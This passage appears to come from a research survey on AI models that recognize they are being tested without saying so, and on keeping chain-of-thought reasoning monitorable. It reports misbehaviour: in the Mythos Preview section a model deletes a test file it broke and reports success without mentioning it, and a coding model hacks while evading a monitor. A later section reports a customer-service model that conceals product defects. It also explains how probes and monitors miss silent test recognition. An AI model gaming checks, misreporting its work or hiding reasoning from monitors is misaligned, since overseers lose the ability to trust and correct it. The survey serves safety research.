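OpenAI had similarly mixed results when it steered o3 along a direction meant to separate evaluation from deployment. Behavior became more aligned on some tests and less aligned on others, and in some cases steering either way removed the misaligned actions. OpenAI concludes that evaluation versus deployment is probably the wrong concept for this model, whose reasoning often discusses rewards and oversight without identifying which setting it is in.

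### Why the findings differ

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing correlations with interventions. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) argue in *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* that mentions of testing make models look safer than they are. Donnelly and colleagues describe part of their evidence as a correlation, often seen across models, between mentioning a test and behaving more safely. This correlation could arise because blatantly harmful requests are both easier to recognize as tests and more likely to be refused.

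In Abdelnabi and Salem's data on the unedited QwQ, 16.4% of passages that mentioned a test came from responses that carried out the harmful request, compared with 38.8% of other passages. Strengthening QwQ's awareness of being tested made it carry out more harmful tool tasks, although the percentages alone might suggest that awareness makes it safer. The two results come from different tasks, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Abdelnabi and Salem believe that the correlation reflects how harmful the requests were.

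Training history matters too. According to *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic steered two of its models away from evaluation awareness, which increased misaligned behavior in Claude Sonnet 4.5 but had little effect on it in Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 had trained on artificial scenarios that offered an opportunity for serious misconduct, much like the scenarios in alignment tests, and Opus 4.5 had not. The post's author guesses that Opus 4.5 depended less on the thought of being tested as a reminder to behave well. The two models mentioned tests at similar rates, so those rates did not predict how much awareness affected their behavior.

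The experiments also measure different behaviors. An agent that breaks rules covertly often weighs whether anyone will notice, so a sentence about being tested bears directly on its decision. Such a sentence has less effect on an answer that the model would have given anyway. The average effect across many ordinary questions can therefore be small even if the effect is large in a few scenarios where the model could gain from misbehaving. Those scenarios may be rare in a benchmark but important for safety.

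For a penalty, the most important difference is whether the researchers changed the model's words or the internal state behind them. Knecht and colleagues changed the words, by editing the reasoning. A model that recognizes a test from the prompt can still recognize it after someone deletes the sentence that says so. If the deletion has little effect, recognition could hardly matter, or it could matter without depending on the sentence. Editing the text can't distinguish these explanations, because it may leave the internal state r unchanged.

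Deckenbach, Puerto and colleagues (2026) provide some support for the second explanation in *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer*. They changed what models had learned in training about how evaluations are designed, but did not alter the text of their reasoning. According to Donnelly and colleagues, this knowledge may make models score safer even when they never mention a test. In these cases, there would be no mentions to penalize, so the higher safety scores would remain.

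This doesn't prove that the models silently recognized individual tests. A model that learns how evaluations work also learns what evaluators count as a safe answer, and it might give such answers everywhere, including in deployment. Part of the improvement in scores would then reflect a real change in behavior. To find out, researchers would have to give the same models matched tasks that look like real use and check whether the improvement carries over.

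The studies that edited reasoning also suggest two ways a penalty could affect test scores. If a model behaves as Schoen and colleagues found, removing its written suspicion could increase covert actions in tests, giving the developer a worse but more realistic score. If it behaves as Knecht and colleagues found, the score would hardly change. The developer then could not tell from the score whether the model had never relied on recognizing tests or still did without saying so.

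## Evidence that models can recognize a test without saying so

If a penalty removed every mention of testing from a model's chain of thought, the developer would need another way to tell whether the model still recognizes tests. Researchers have asked models afterwards whether they recognized a test, examined their activations, and trained them to give a separate sign when they recognize one. All three methods suggest that models recognize more tests than they mention, though how many more is much less certain.

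### Claude Opus 4.6, asked and unasked

The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6, in two ways. It counted how often each model mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test, and it asked the model after the interaction whether it had been a test. The first two rows of the table below show the results, which Donnelly and colleagues quote from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6. The other two rows follow from v = r × m, assuming that the rate when asked equals r, the share of tests the model recognizes.

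| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned a test unprompted | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Implied share of recognized tests that it mentioned | 88% | 5% |
| Implied share of all tests recognized silently | 1.5% | 43.2% |

On this reading, Opus 4.6 recognized nearly four times as many tests as Opus 4.5 but said so unprompted in only one in 20 of those cases. A developer who counted only unprompted mentions would have concluded that test awareness had fallen by about 80%.

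However, how often a model says "test" when asked may not be a good measure of recognition. The question suggests that the interaction might have been a test, which the model may not have considered while it was working. By then the model can also look back over the whole interaction, including clues that came after its important decisions. A high rate could also occur because the model tends to answer "test" whatever the interaction was. For example, a model that gave this answer for 45% of tests and 40% of real conversations would hardly be distinguishing between them.

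The error could also go the other way. Opus 4.5 mentioned tests almost as often as it identified them when asked, so either it mentioned nearly every test it recognized or it tended to answer "no" to the question. The implied 43.2% for Opus 4.6 is therefore very uncertain. But the figures are good evidence against the most reassuring explanation for the drop in mentions, that the newer model recognizes fewer tests.

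In a passage quoted in the blog post *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, Anthropic reports an improvement in verbalized awareness but cautions that Opus 4.6 can often tell tests from real use without saying so. The post's author expects future models to get better at recognizing tests and to mention it less. The author thinks some of this silence may be strategic, and some may occur because the tests are so obvious to the model that it doesn't need to deliberate about them.

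External testers of Claude Mythos Preview reproduced real deployment tasks with evaluation software and asked models to tell the originals from the reproductions. This measure takes false alarms into account. Anthropic reports the accuracy of three models and how often each mentioned testing, unprompted, in separate tests of whether it would compromise AI safety research.

| | Accuracy when asked | Mentions when not asked |
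|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (early version) | 78% | 12% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 66% | 16% |

Sonnet 4.6 was the least accurate and mentioned testing the most, while Opus 4.6 was nearly as accurate as Mythos Preview and never mentioned it. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a developer can't rank models by their ability to recognize tests from how often they mention them. The testers thought the models could probably represent these evaluations as tests without saying so, and that the absence of sabotage in the unprompted tests should therefore be interpreted cautiously.

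In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe tests in which a model works as a research assistant inside an AI laboratory and has opportunities to sabotage safety research. They analyze the model's ability to distinguish tests from deployment separately from its tendency to do so.

According to Donnelly and colleagues, later system cards, including Anthropic's for Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's for GPT-5.5, still report how often models verbalize awareness of being tested. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card*, a critique published on LessWrong, argues that Anthropic still underestimates that model's evaluation awareness, partly because monitoring the chain of thought misses reasoning the model doesn't write out.

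### Unwritten suspicion in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic also looked for suspicion of being tested in Mythos Preview's activations. It used an activation verbalizer, a tool that translates activations into short plain-language descriptions, on transcripts from its automated behavioral audits. In these audits, another model plays the user and tries to draw out bad behavior. Anthropic first removed scenarios that mentioned evaluation or monitoring.

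The researchers applied the verbalizer at the start of each of Mythos Preview's turns, where the model often stores information about the response it is going to write. They then graded the verbalizer's descriptions and, separately, the model's written text for signs that the model took the conversation to be a test.

Anthropic found no sign of awareness in 83.0% of turns and ambiguous signs in 9.4%. The remaining 7.6% showed awareness, which the model usually had not put into words. Counted by conversation, 71.3% showed no unverbalized awareness, and Anthropic gives the remaining share, roughly 29%, as its main result. The figure for conversations is higher because a single turn showing such awareness is enough for the whole conversation to count. If every turn had an independent 7.6% chance of showing awareness, a four-turn conversation would have a 27% chance of including at least one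 such turn.

In one scenario, Mythos Preview was the shopping assistant for an illegal online marketplace, and a user asked it to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused, and its written reasoning was about the dangers of nuclear proliferation. The verbalizer's descriptions included "constructed dialogue for training or evaluation purposes".

A sensible reader would also suspect a test here, so the verbalizer's description is plausible. But the verbalizer may be detecting only that the scenario is artificial, which doesn't establish that the model concluded it was being tested or used that conclusion. A probe that Anthropic built for the same purpose was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. An earlier version of the model provides better evidence that such representations matter. Suppressing related internal directions in that version reduced mentions of testing and moderately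 increased misbehavior.

Anthropic also ran the verbalizer on 465 transcripts of its own staff's coding sessions. Only seven of about 2,700 turns (0.3%) showed awareness, so the tool does not find suspicion everywhere. But ordinary coding has much lower stakes than buying uranium. A fairer comparison would use real conversations with equally high stakes, where Anthropic accepts that the rate of false suspicion might be higher.

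In a small number of training episodes, the verbalizer also detected unwritten reasoning about graders. In one, the task prohibited macros, but the model used them and added an unused variable, No_macro_used=True, at the top of its script. The verbalizer described the variable as a signal to "potential checkers", although the model had written nothing about being checked.

In another episode, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying one. It then reported success without mentioning the deletion. According to the instructions, most of its reward would come from making the tests pass, but it never discussed grading in its text. The verbalizer found reasoning about a grader, such as worry about being "penalized for deleting tests", in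 about 10% of the tokens.

This is close to obfuscated reward hacking, since the model cheats and doesn't write down everything that seems relevant to its decision. But the deletion was visible, and Anthropic did not test whether the hidden reasoning about the grader influenced the deletion. A second tool for reading activations found signs of deliberate rule-breaking but no signs of reasoning about a grader. Anthropic suspects that the tool missed that reasoning.

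### OLMo 3 through its stages of training

Commercial models differ in too many ways for outsiders to trace a change in mentions of testing to one cause. OLMo 3 is more useful because its developers published versions from every stage of training. In *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) gave these versions the same 444 safety prompts, running each prompt eight times. A language model judged whether each chain of thought mentioned the possibility of being in a test.

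After pretraining, only about 1.2% of chains of thought mentioned tests. Mentions became much more common during supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example responses. They fell sharply after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then raised them again, by about half on average and by a factor of 2 to 2.5 on Fortress, the benchmark with the most realistic prompts. OLMo 3.1, which had about three more weeks of this reinforcement learning, mentions tests roughly twice as often as OLMo 3.

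The training data explains part of this pattern. Bharadwaj and Kirk compared responses to 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the fine-tuning and the DPO data. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the fine-tuning responses, and 21% of them mentioned a test, so the model was learning to imitate such remarks. In the DPO data, 8% of the preferred responses mentioned a test, compared with 1.6% of the rejected ones.

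The DPO figures make the fall in mentions surprising. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that 8% is still well below the level in the earlier data, so the model learned from many preferred responses with no such remark. A commenter on their post objects that this isn't how DPO works. The loss for one pair is

−log σ( β [ log π(preferred)/π₀(preferred) − log π(rejected)/π₀(rejected) ] ),

where π is the probability that the model gives to a response, π₀ is the probability before this stage, β is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two responses matters. If mentions occur independently in the two responses, about 7.9% of pairs have one only in the preferred response and about 1.5% only in the rejected one. Considered alone, these pairs should have made mentions more common.

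Mentions of testing fell sharply in a stage whose training pairs, if anything, favored them. The fall therefore probably came from another difference between the responses, such as style, or from the way the effect depends on the prompt. A developer who sees such a fall can't assume that anyone penalized the mentions.

These results cover only what the models wrote, but *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* measured activations at the same stages. In both sizes of OLMo 3, a probe separated test prompts from real conversations better after supervised fine-tuning than before it. After that stage, the probe's accuracy stayed about the same, and the direction it used in the activations hardly changed. The share of the 32-billion-parameter model's responses with any sign of verbalized awareness rose from 3.4% after fine-tuning to 6.1% in the final version. The model's tendency to mention tests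 seems to have changed more than its internal distinction between tests and real use.

The same study checked, in all six of its models, whether prompts with higher probe scores also led to more mentions of tests in the text. The rank correlation between the two stayed below 0.19 in absolute value, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. In four of the six models, the best correlation was no better than that of a random direction. However, pushing the activations toward the "test" side did make models mention tests more, so the direction can affect the text even though it doesn't predict which prompts will lead to a mention.

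None of these results shows that a penalty kept a model from saying it recognized a test. The accidental grading of Mythos Preview's reasoning might have contributed to its silence, but nobody has measured how much. Models also rarely mention being tested in some cases where there is no suspicion that their reasoning was graded. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no verbalized awareness in most of the open-weight models it surveyed on scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave. To learn whether a model can recognize a test without saying so, researchers need a model whose recognition they can observe by other means.

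### A model trained to mark tests silently

Donnelly and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B to put the section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognizes a test, and to keep all discussion of tests out of its chain of thought. They call this sign the marker. It has no prior connection with testing, so a monitor that doesn't know its meaning can't infer anything from it. The researchers can use it to label each prompt by whether the model recognized a test.

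They first taught the model the rule indirectly, with a method called synthetic document fine-tuning. They invented a company, Guild AI, whose X100 models add § to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. GPT-4.1 then wrote 164,470 documents set in this fictional world, such as blog posts and academic papers, totaling about 90 million tokens. Qwen learned to predict this text, as a model does with documents in pretraining. A system prompt could then tell Qwen that it was an X100 model.

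After this stage the model used the marker, but it also reasoned at length about whether it was in a test and whether to add the marker. More than half of its transcripts contained words such as "marker". To remove this discussion, the researchers collected benchmark transcripts that contained the marker and transcripts without it from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, edited the chains of thought to remove any talk of tests or the marker, changing as little else as possible.

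The organism first trained by imitation on 5,000 of these edited transcripts, then with DPO on 31,644 pairs. Each edited transcript appeared in two pairs, with a different rejected response in each.

| Source of prompt | Preferred response | Rejected for its reasoning | Rejected for its reasoning and marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Edited reasoning, marker | Original reasoning, marker | Original reasoning, no marker |
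| WildChat | Edited reasoning, no marker | Original reasoning, no marker | Original reasoning, marker |

This is a form of CoT pressure, but unlike an ordinary penalty on mentions of testing, it also favors using the marker correctly.

### What the marker shows

Donnelly and colleagues ran the original model and the organism on 16 sets of prompts. The organism's system prompt identified it as an X100 model. A language model checked the reasoning for two types of remark, that the user intends to test the model and that the question looks like a test question. The table gives the share of chains of thought with each type of remark for five of the sets.

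| Prompts | Original: intent | Original: test question | Organism: intent | Organism: test question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 0.0% | 34.5% | 0.0% | 17.0% |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 1.5% | 44.5% | 1.0% | 11.0% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 14.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Agentic Misalignment (simulated workplaces) | 13.5% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 9.5% | 7.5% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

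Both types of remark became much rarer, and remarks about intent almost disappeared. Some of the decrease may come from shorter reasoning. On BBH, for example, the organism's typical response, including its reasoning, was about a fifth as long as the original model's. Its accuracy also fell slightly, from 95.2% to 92.3%.

The next table shows how often the organism used the marker on the same prompts, with and without an added sentence about its situation.

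| Prompts | No added sentence | "Undergoing capability evaluation" | "Deployed" for a customer | "Not currently being evaluated" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 99.7% | 99.9% | 98.3% | 0.1% |
| BBH | 63.2% | 83.3% | 61.0% | 0.9% |
| HarmBench | 5.0% | 94.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Agentic Misalignment | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| WildChat | 14.8% | 62.1% | 7.6% | 0.2% |

On MMLU, the organism marked nearly every question as a test but mentioned a test question in only 17% of its chains of thought. Of the 714 marked chains of thought that the judge read across all 16 sets, 87% did not mention a test question. A developer who relied on the text would have missed most of the cases that the organism marked as tests.

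The added sentences are evidence that the marker is not simply a response to exam formats. When the system prompt said that the model was not being evaluated, the model used the marker on 0.1% of MMLU questions, though the questions had not changed. The increase when the model was told that it was being evaluated is less informative, because some of the training transcripts used the same sentence. Telling the model that it was deployed made little difference on MMLU, perhaps because someone can also test a deployed model.

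The experiment still can't show that the sentences changed anything like a belief. The organism may have learned to follow a statement about evaluation in the system prompt directly, and to rely on the format of the question only when there is no such statement. That would produce the same numbers in the table as a change in belief.

The marker also reflects only some of the original model's remarks about being tested. On prompts where the original model had remarked on a test question, the organism used the marker 72.4% of the time, compared with 16.5% on other prompts. But where the original model had remarked on the user's intent to test it, the organism used the marker only 10.6% of the time, less than the 23.7% on other prompts. The marker is therefore a poor guide to suspicion about intent, which is the more relevant type for safety tests because they often disguise the question as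 an ordinary request.

A missing marker doesn't prove that the organism failed to recognize a test either. In the simulated workplaces, the organism almost never used the marker, even when the system prompt said it was being evaluated. These prompts look very different from the training prompts, so the habit of adding the marker probably didn't carry over.

### Why the experiment does not settle what a penalty would do

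Donnelly and colleagues show that training can remove most talk of tests from a model's chain of thought while the model still responds to signs of a test. This answers the objection that recognizing a test and mentioning it are too closely connected for training to separate, at least for obvious cues such as an exam format.

But the training deliberately preserved the marker. Every benchmark transcript that the organism imitated contained it, and half of the DPO pairs for benchmark prompts rejected a response without it. If the organism had stopped recognizing tests, it could not have told when to use the marker and would have done worse in training. Recognition was therefore useful, as in the previous section's case where recognizing a test raises the reward. If training only penalized the words and did not reward recognition, the model could stop recognizing tests without doing worse.

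A closer experiment would start with the model after the document stage, when it already uses the marker and talks about it, and penalize only the talk, without rewarding or penalizing use of the marker. If the model kept using the marker on exam questions, it would still be recognizing tests despite the penalty. If it stopped, it might no longer recognize tests, or it might only have lost the habit of marking them. The sentence about undergoing an evaluation could help distinguish these explanations. A model that still used the marker when told about a test, but not when it had to infer one, would probably have lost some of its ability to recognize tests.

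The marker also makes the organism's awareness less hidden than the silent awareness that developers worry about. Donnelly and colleagues acknowledge that it explicitly substitutes for a remark about testing. An ordinary model that learned not to mention tests would have no reason to produce such a marker.

### Detecting silent recognition from activations

Donnelly and colleagues used the marker as a label to check whether existing methods detect silent recognition. They developed all the methods on the original model, so none could rely on what the organism had learned about the marker. They then applied the methods to the organism's activations at 11 points in the prompt, reasoning and answer, all before the marker appeared.

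Linear probes are the simplest of these methods. A typical probe takes the average activation over examples of one type, subtracts the average over examples of another, and measures how far a new activation points in the resulting direction. The researchers tested ten probes, some built from contrasting sentences such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator:" and "You are talking to a real user:", and others from passages in which the original model had said it suspected a test.

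The Jacobian Lens estimates which words an activation makes more likely later. It replaces the remaining layers of the network with an averaged linear approximation of their effect. The researchers added up the probabilities it gave to words about evaluation and, in the most successful version, compared these with the probabilities for words about deployment.

An Activation Oracle is a copy of the model that has learned to answer questions about an activation inserted into its first layer. The question here was whether the model believed it was being evaluated or deployed. Anthropic describes its activation verbalizer as related to this method.

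The researchers scored each method by its AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a randomly chosen response with the marker gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. The table shows the best version of each method, with readings taken just before the organism began to reason.

| Prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation Oracle |
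|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with added test cues) | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers (harmful agent tasks with test-like placeholders) | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

No method did well on all four sets, and on Triggers none could be distinguished from guessing. The BBH results probably make the methods look better than they are. Every BBH prompt begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and this first word alone predicts the marker with an AUC of 0.973, so a method could score well by detecting the prompt's wording. Reporting the best of many versions also raises the scores in the table. The researchers chose among 18 versions of the oracle by their results on these same prompts, and the original model, without the oracle's training, reached 0.580 when selected the same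 way.

To illustrate what a median of 0.717 would mean in practice, suppose a model silently recognizes 150 of 1,000 tests, and the detector's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for recognized tests and one for the rest. If the developer accepts false alarms on 10% of the other 850 tests, the detector wrongly flags 85 of them and correctly flags about 48 of the 150 recognized tests. It therefore misses about two thirds of the recognized tests, and nearly two thirds of its flags are wrong.

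The probes based on contrasting sentences did worst, with medians between 0.45 and 0.56. One of them used the same 16 pairs of sentences as the more successful probes in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. The probes in that paper only had to identify which collection a prompt came from, and differences in topic or style can reveal that.

Even so, pushing activations along this probe's direction toward "evaluation" raised the organism's marker rate on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 0.2%. So a direction can change a model's behavior without being a reliable detector.

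The weak results don't prove that silent recognition is undetectable. The model organism might recognize some tests only after it starts reasoning, and most methods worked best before then. Its training may also have changed its activations enough that methods developed on the original model work less well. But its recognition should be relatively easy to detect because it responds to conspicuous cues.

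This is a reason to treat Anthropic's 29% for Mythos Preview with caution. Anthropic used a different tool on a much more capable model, so the AUCs don't apply to it. The low rate in coding sessions suggests that Anthropic's tool seldom raises false alarms on ordinary work, but Anthropic had no equivalent of the marker, so it couldn't count the cases the tool missed. The true share could be higher or lower than 29%.

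### Type hints as a sign of recognition

*Can Models be Evaluation Aware Without Explicit Verbalization?* describes an earlier model organism based on a similar idea. Hua and colleagues trained a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model to write type hints in its Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. Type hints are optional notes on what kind of data a function takes and returns, so they make the test behavior visible without affecting what the program does. The model also learned to treat any interaction with a fictional evaluation company, Wood Labs, as a test. Hua and colleagues used the model to show that steering a model's activations toward deployment can reduce its test behavior.

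Donnelly and colleagues see two main limitations in using this design to study models that recognize a test without saying so. The sign appears only in code, and nothing in training discourages the model from talking about tests. Their own organism can also infer a test from cues in an ordinary prompt, whereas Hua's responds to a cue it was trained on.

Several researchers have nevertheless used Hua's model organisms to look for unstated recognition of tests. *Measuring non verbalised eval awareness by implanting eval*, by a member of the UK AI Security Institute, compares how many more type hints the model writes in tests with how much awareness of being tested appears in its chain of thought. If the model writes more type hints in tests even when its reasoning doesn't mention a test, it sometimes recognizes tests without saying so.

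Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, took this further by resampling. They had the organism regenerate passages of its reasoning that mentioned a test until no detectable mention remained, then compared how often it used type hints in matched test and deployment prompts. A gap of 7.0% remained in the Nemotron organism, and 65.3% in a smaller one based on Qwen3.5.

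Resampling comes closer than Donnelly's training to the first effect of a penalty, because it selects attempts that don't mention a test from an unpenalized model. In both model organisms, those attempts still showed test behavior, so a penalty would have some silent recognition to reinforce from the start. The amount differed greatly between the two, and researchers had trained both to associate tests with type hints. An ordinary model's behavior might depend more on what it writes about the test.

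Probes did better in Montoya and colleagues' experiment than in Donnelly's. Montoya and colleagues trained the probes on contrasts between tests and deployment that were unrelated to code, then applied them to coding responses with mentions of testing removed. The AUC was 0.81 for Nemotron and 0.71 for Qwen3.5. The task was probably easier than Donnelly's, since it seems the probes only had to distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts in a model organism trained to respond strongly to the difference. Donnelly's probes had to predict which individual prompts the model would treat as tests, which is what a developer would need to know after penalizing mentions of testing.

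## Alternatives to penalizing the reasoning

When a model's chain of thought contains plans to hack or suspicions that it is being tested, a developer can respond without penalizing them. Some alternatives leave the reasoning alone and change the graders, tasks or tests. Others train the reasoning, but reward the model for revealing more in it.

### Keeping graders blind to the reasoning

The simplest policy is to delete the chain of thought from each transcript before a grader sees it. OpenAI says this training teaches a model that its chain of thought is a private space where it can think anything without punishment. Baker and colleagues recommended the policy for frontier models, and Anthropic also tries to follow it, although OpenAI and Anthropic have both broken it by accident. Redwood Research hopes OpenAI's automatic detection system will prevent this from happening again.

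Other recommendations are less specific. Korbak and colleagues ask frontier developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers create standard monitorability evaluations, run them on their models and publish the results.

This policy gives the grader less information, because it can't see the reasoning. If an agent writes down a plan to hack and then hides the hack well in its code, the grader gives it full reward and training reinforces the hack, even though the developer can still read the plan. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* also found that penalties on the output can obfuscate the reasoning.

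### Repairing the tasks

The developer can use evidence of hacking to fix the environment, as OpenAI did in its frontier training run. Unlike a penalty on the reasoning, closing a loophole removes the reward for exploiting it whether or not the model reveals the hack in its chain of thought, so training can reinforce only genuine work.

Repairs take engineers' time and cover only the flaws that somebody has found. Fixing only the hacks that a monitor flags may also favor hacks that it misses, although Baker and colleagues wrote, in a passage quoted by thezvi, that they had not yet found empirical evidence of this.

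One way to reduce that risk is to look for flaws in the reward without using the chain of thought. A developer could use Yan and Hewitt's method, in which a language model describes what a flawed reward favors. They sampled attempts at 50 fixed prompts every 10 training steps, then selected the five prompts on which scores varied most. The language model wrote eight candidate descriptions from the attempts at those five. To check the descriptions, they added each one to an untrained model's prompt and kept the one that increased its reward most.

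In the task of scoring two answers, one description of the reward was that it "favors the response authored by Gemini, regardless of response quality". A developer could use such a description to correct the reward. The models had rarely mentioned this bias in their reasoning, so monitoring the reasoning would probably not have revealed it. The method may work less well on a flaw that models exploit only occasionally, because the scores would contain fewer examples.

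### Showing users a summary

Users like to see a model's reasoning, which gives developers a reason to train the reasoning to be presentable. Showing a summary instead can satisfy users without that training. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI shows only summaries of its reasoning models' chains of thought. Anthropic's interface for developers can return the raw text, a summary or neither. Google's Vertex AI shows the full reasoning in its console, but programs that call the model receive only a cryptographic signature.

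thezvi suggests two ways to show users as much as possible. In one, the model first reasons briefly and privately about whether the question and the reasoning it will need are safe to show. If they are, the user sees the full reasoning that follows, and otherwise the developer hides or summarizes it. In the other, a summarizer checks the finished chain of thought and passes it on unchanged if it is safe. If it isn't, the summarizer tells the user so and gives whatever information it can.

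Showing users a summary instead of the full reasoning protects the reasoning only if users' ratings of the summary don't affect how the model reasons. A developer could ensure this by having a separate model write the summaries and using the ratings to train only that model. One drawback is that outside researchers can't read the original reasoning, which makes it harder for them to check whether it has become less informative.

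### The monitorability tax

The monitorability tax is the extra cost or loss of performance that a developer accepts to keep a model easy to monitor. Much of it comes from longer reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer chains of thought are usually more monitorable, and that a small model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that reasons briefly.

The computation needed to generate text is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters solves a task in 500 tokens, and a model with 30 billion needs 3,000. The larger model uses 100 × 500 = 50,000 units of computation and the smaller one uses 30 × 3,000 = 90,000, so the tax is the extra 80%.

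thezvi argues that developers should often be willing to pay, even for selfish reasons. Many users would pay several times as much for a model that was 10% more reliable on important tasks, and a developer can deploy a model more widely if it can trust it. But some of the benefit of safe AI goes to the public, so companies will be tempted to spend too little. Writing in 2025, thezvi did not yet think that long additional reasoning purely for monitoring was worth its price.

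Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, whom thezvi quotes, is more pessimistic. He expects researchers to discover that models perform better with reasoning that people can't read. Companies would then have to give up readable reasoning, fall behind their competitors, or agree with each other and with governments to keep it. He thinks most would give it up.

### Rewarding informative reasoning

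Anwar and colleagues tried to train models to reason more informatively by rewarding reasoning that makes the model's output easier to predict, whatever the output is. The more obvious method, rewarding a model when a monitor reaches the correct verdict, requires knowing in advance which misbehavior to look for.

Their measure is the mutual information between the chain of thought and the output, given the prompt. It is the amount that reading the chain of thought reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output, beyond what the prompt already reveals:

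I(O; Z | X) = E[ log π(o | x, z) − log π(o | x) ].

Here x is the prompt, z the chain of thought, o the output and π the model's probability. To estimate it, the researchers sample n attempts at the same prompt and calculate how probable each output would have been after each of the n chains of thought. The reward for one attempt is

r = (1/|o|) × [ log π(o | x, z) − log( average of π(o | x, zₖ) over all n chains of thought ) ],

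where |o| is the length of the output.

For example, suppose an agent makes four attempts at a coding task, and in one it writes a plan to edit a test and then edits it. The edit has a probability of 0.8 after this chain of thought, and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after the other three. The average is 0.3, so the reward for the reasoning, before dividing by length, is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If all four chains of thought had read like ordinary debugging and the edit had a probability of 0.3 after each, the reward would be log(0.3/0.3) = 0, so the agent would get no reward for reasoning that didn't reveal the hack. Calculating this reward doesn't require a monitor.

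The most informative quarter of attempts at each prompt all receive the same capped reward, so training concentrates on the rest. Without this cap, a model could raise its average by improving chains of thought that were already clear.

An earlier paper by Anwar and colleagues shows that some mutual information is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient. Even when mutual information is high, a monitor may not be able to interpret the reasoning. For example, a model could learn to mention the weather whenever it was about to edit a test. Its reasoning would then predict the edit very well, but only for a reader who knew what mentioning the weather meant.

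To discourage this, the researchers limit how much the trained model's outputs after a given chain of thought can differ from the original model's outputs after the same text. They measure the difference with the χ² divergence and keep it below a budget, ε. In the original model, a remark about the weather does not lead to test editing, so using the remark as a code for test editing would use up the budget. A larger ε lets the model change more.

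Under the limit, the model can still keep hacking and write reasoning that reveals the hack, which Anwar and colleagues call revelation. It can instead switch to reasoning that leads to honest work, which they call replacement. The reward does not favor either option.

### Three models with degraded reasoning

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on three models whose chains of thought had become less informative for different reasons. One was the small coding model described earlier, which had learned to hack while evading a monitor. Another was a customer-service version of GPT-OSS-120B, based on work by Haskins and colleagues (2026). It was trained on invented documents that first taught it to conceal product defects. They then described a monitor that would have it shut down if its reasoning revealed the concealment. The model became harder to monitor even though the documents contained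 no examples of disguised reasoning and no reward was applied to its chain of thought.

The table shows how often each model misbehaved, how much of this the monitor caught, and roughly how many cases it would miss in 1,000 attempts. For the customer-service model, misbehavior means denying a defect that the product has.

| Model | Misbehavior | Monitor's recall | Missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
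| Coding, before repair | 86.3% | 1.4% | 850 |
| Coding, after repair | 26.6% | 37.4% | 170 |
| Coding, repaired without the limit | 10.7% | 54.5% | 50 |
| Customer service, before repair | 55.6% | 39.5% | 340 |
| Customer service, after repair | 24.5% | 93.1% | 17 |
| Customer service, repaired without the limit | 0% | not applicable | 0 |

Without the limit, the coding model's result seems better, but the model solved only 20.7% of its problems, compared with 48.6% with the limit. Most of its attempts without the limit were ordinary failures. The monitor also raised many more false alarms, so only about 23% of its flags were real hacks, compared with 77% with the limit. The customer-service model did better without the limit, at least on this test.

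Much of the coding model's improvement came from replacing its usual reasoning with honest reasoning. The unrepaired model solved 47.6% of the problems when given the repaired model's chains of thought, compared with 12.0% when it used its own. It could already write correct code after honest reasoning but rarely reasoned that way.

The third model was a version of GPT-OSS-120B trained to shorten its reasoning. On difficult science questions, the repair recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability, as rated by a language model, and kept 80.2% of the reduction in tokens. It recovered 42.4% on a set of questions covering many subjects and 23.6% on competition mathematics. These exact percentages should be treated with some caution, because an appendix lists the repaired model's rating on the science questions as 3.47, slightly below the 3.48 that the main text lists for the model before repair.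 The two ratings probably come from different rounds of scoring.

A related test on science questions shows how many extra tokens monitorability requires. The median chain of thought had 681 tokens in the original model, 230 after shortening and 311 after repair. The repaired model therefore used about 35% more tokens than the shortened model, but still less than half as many as the original.

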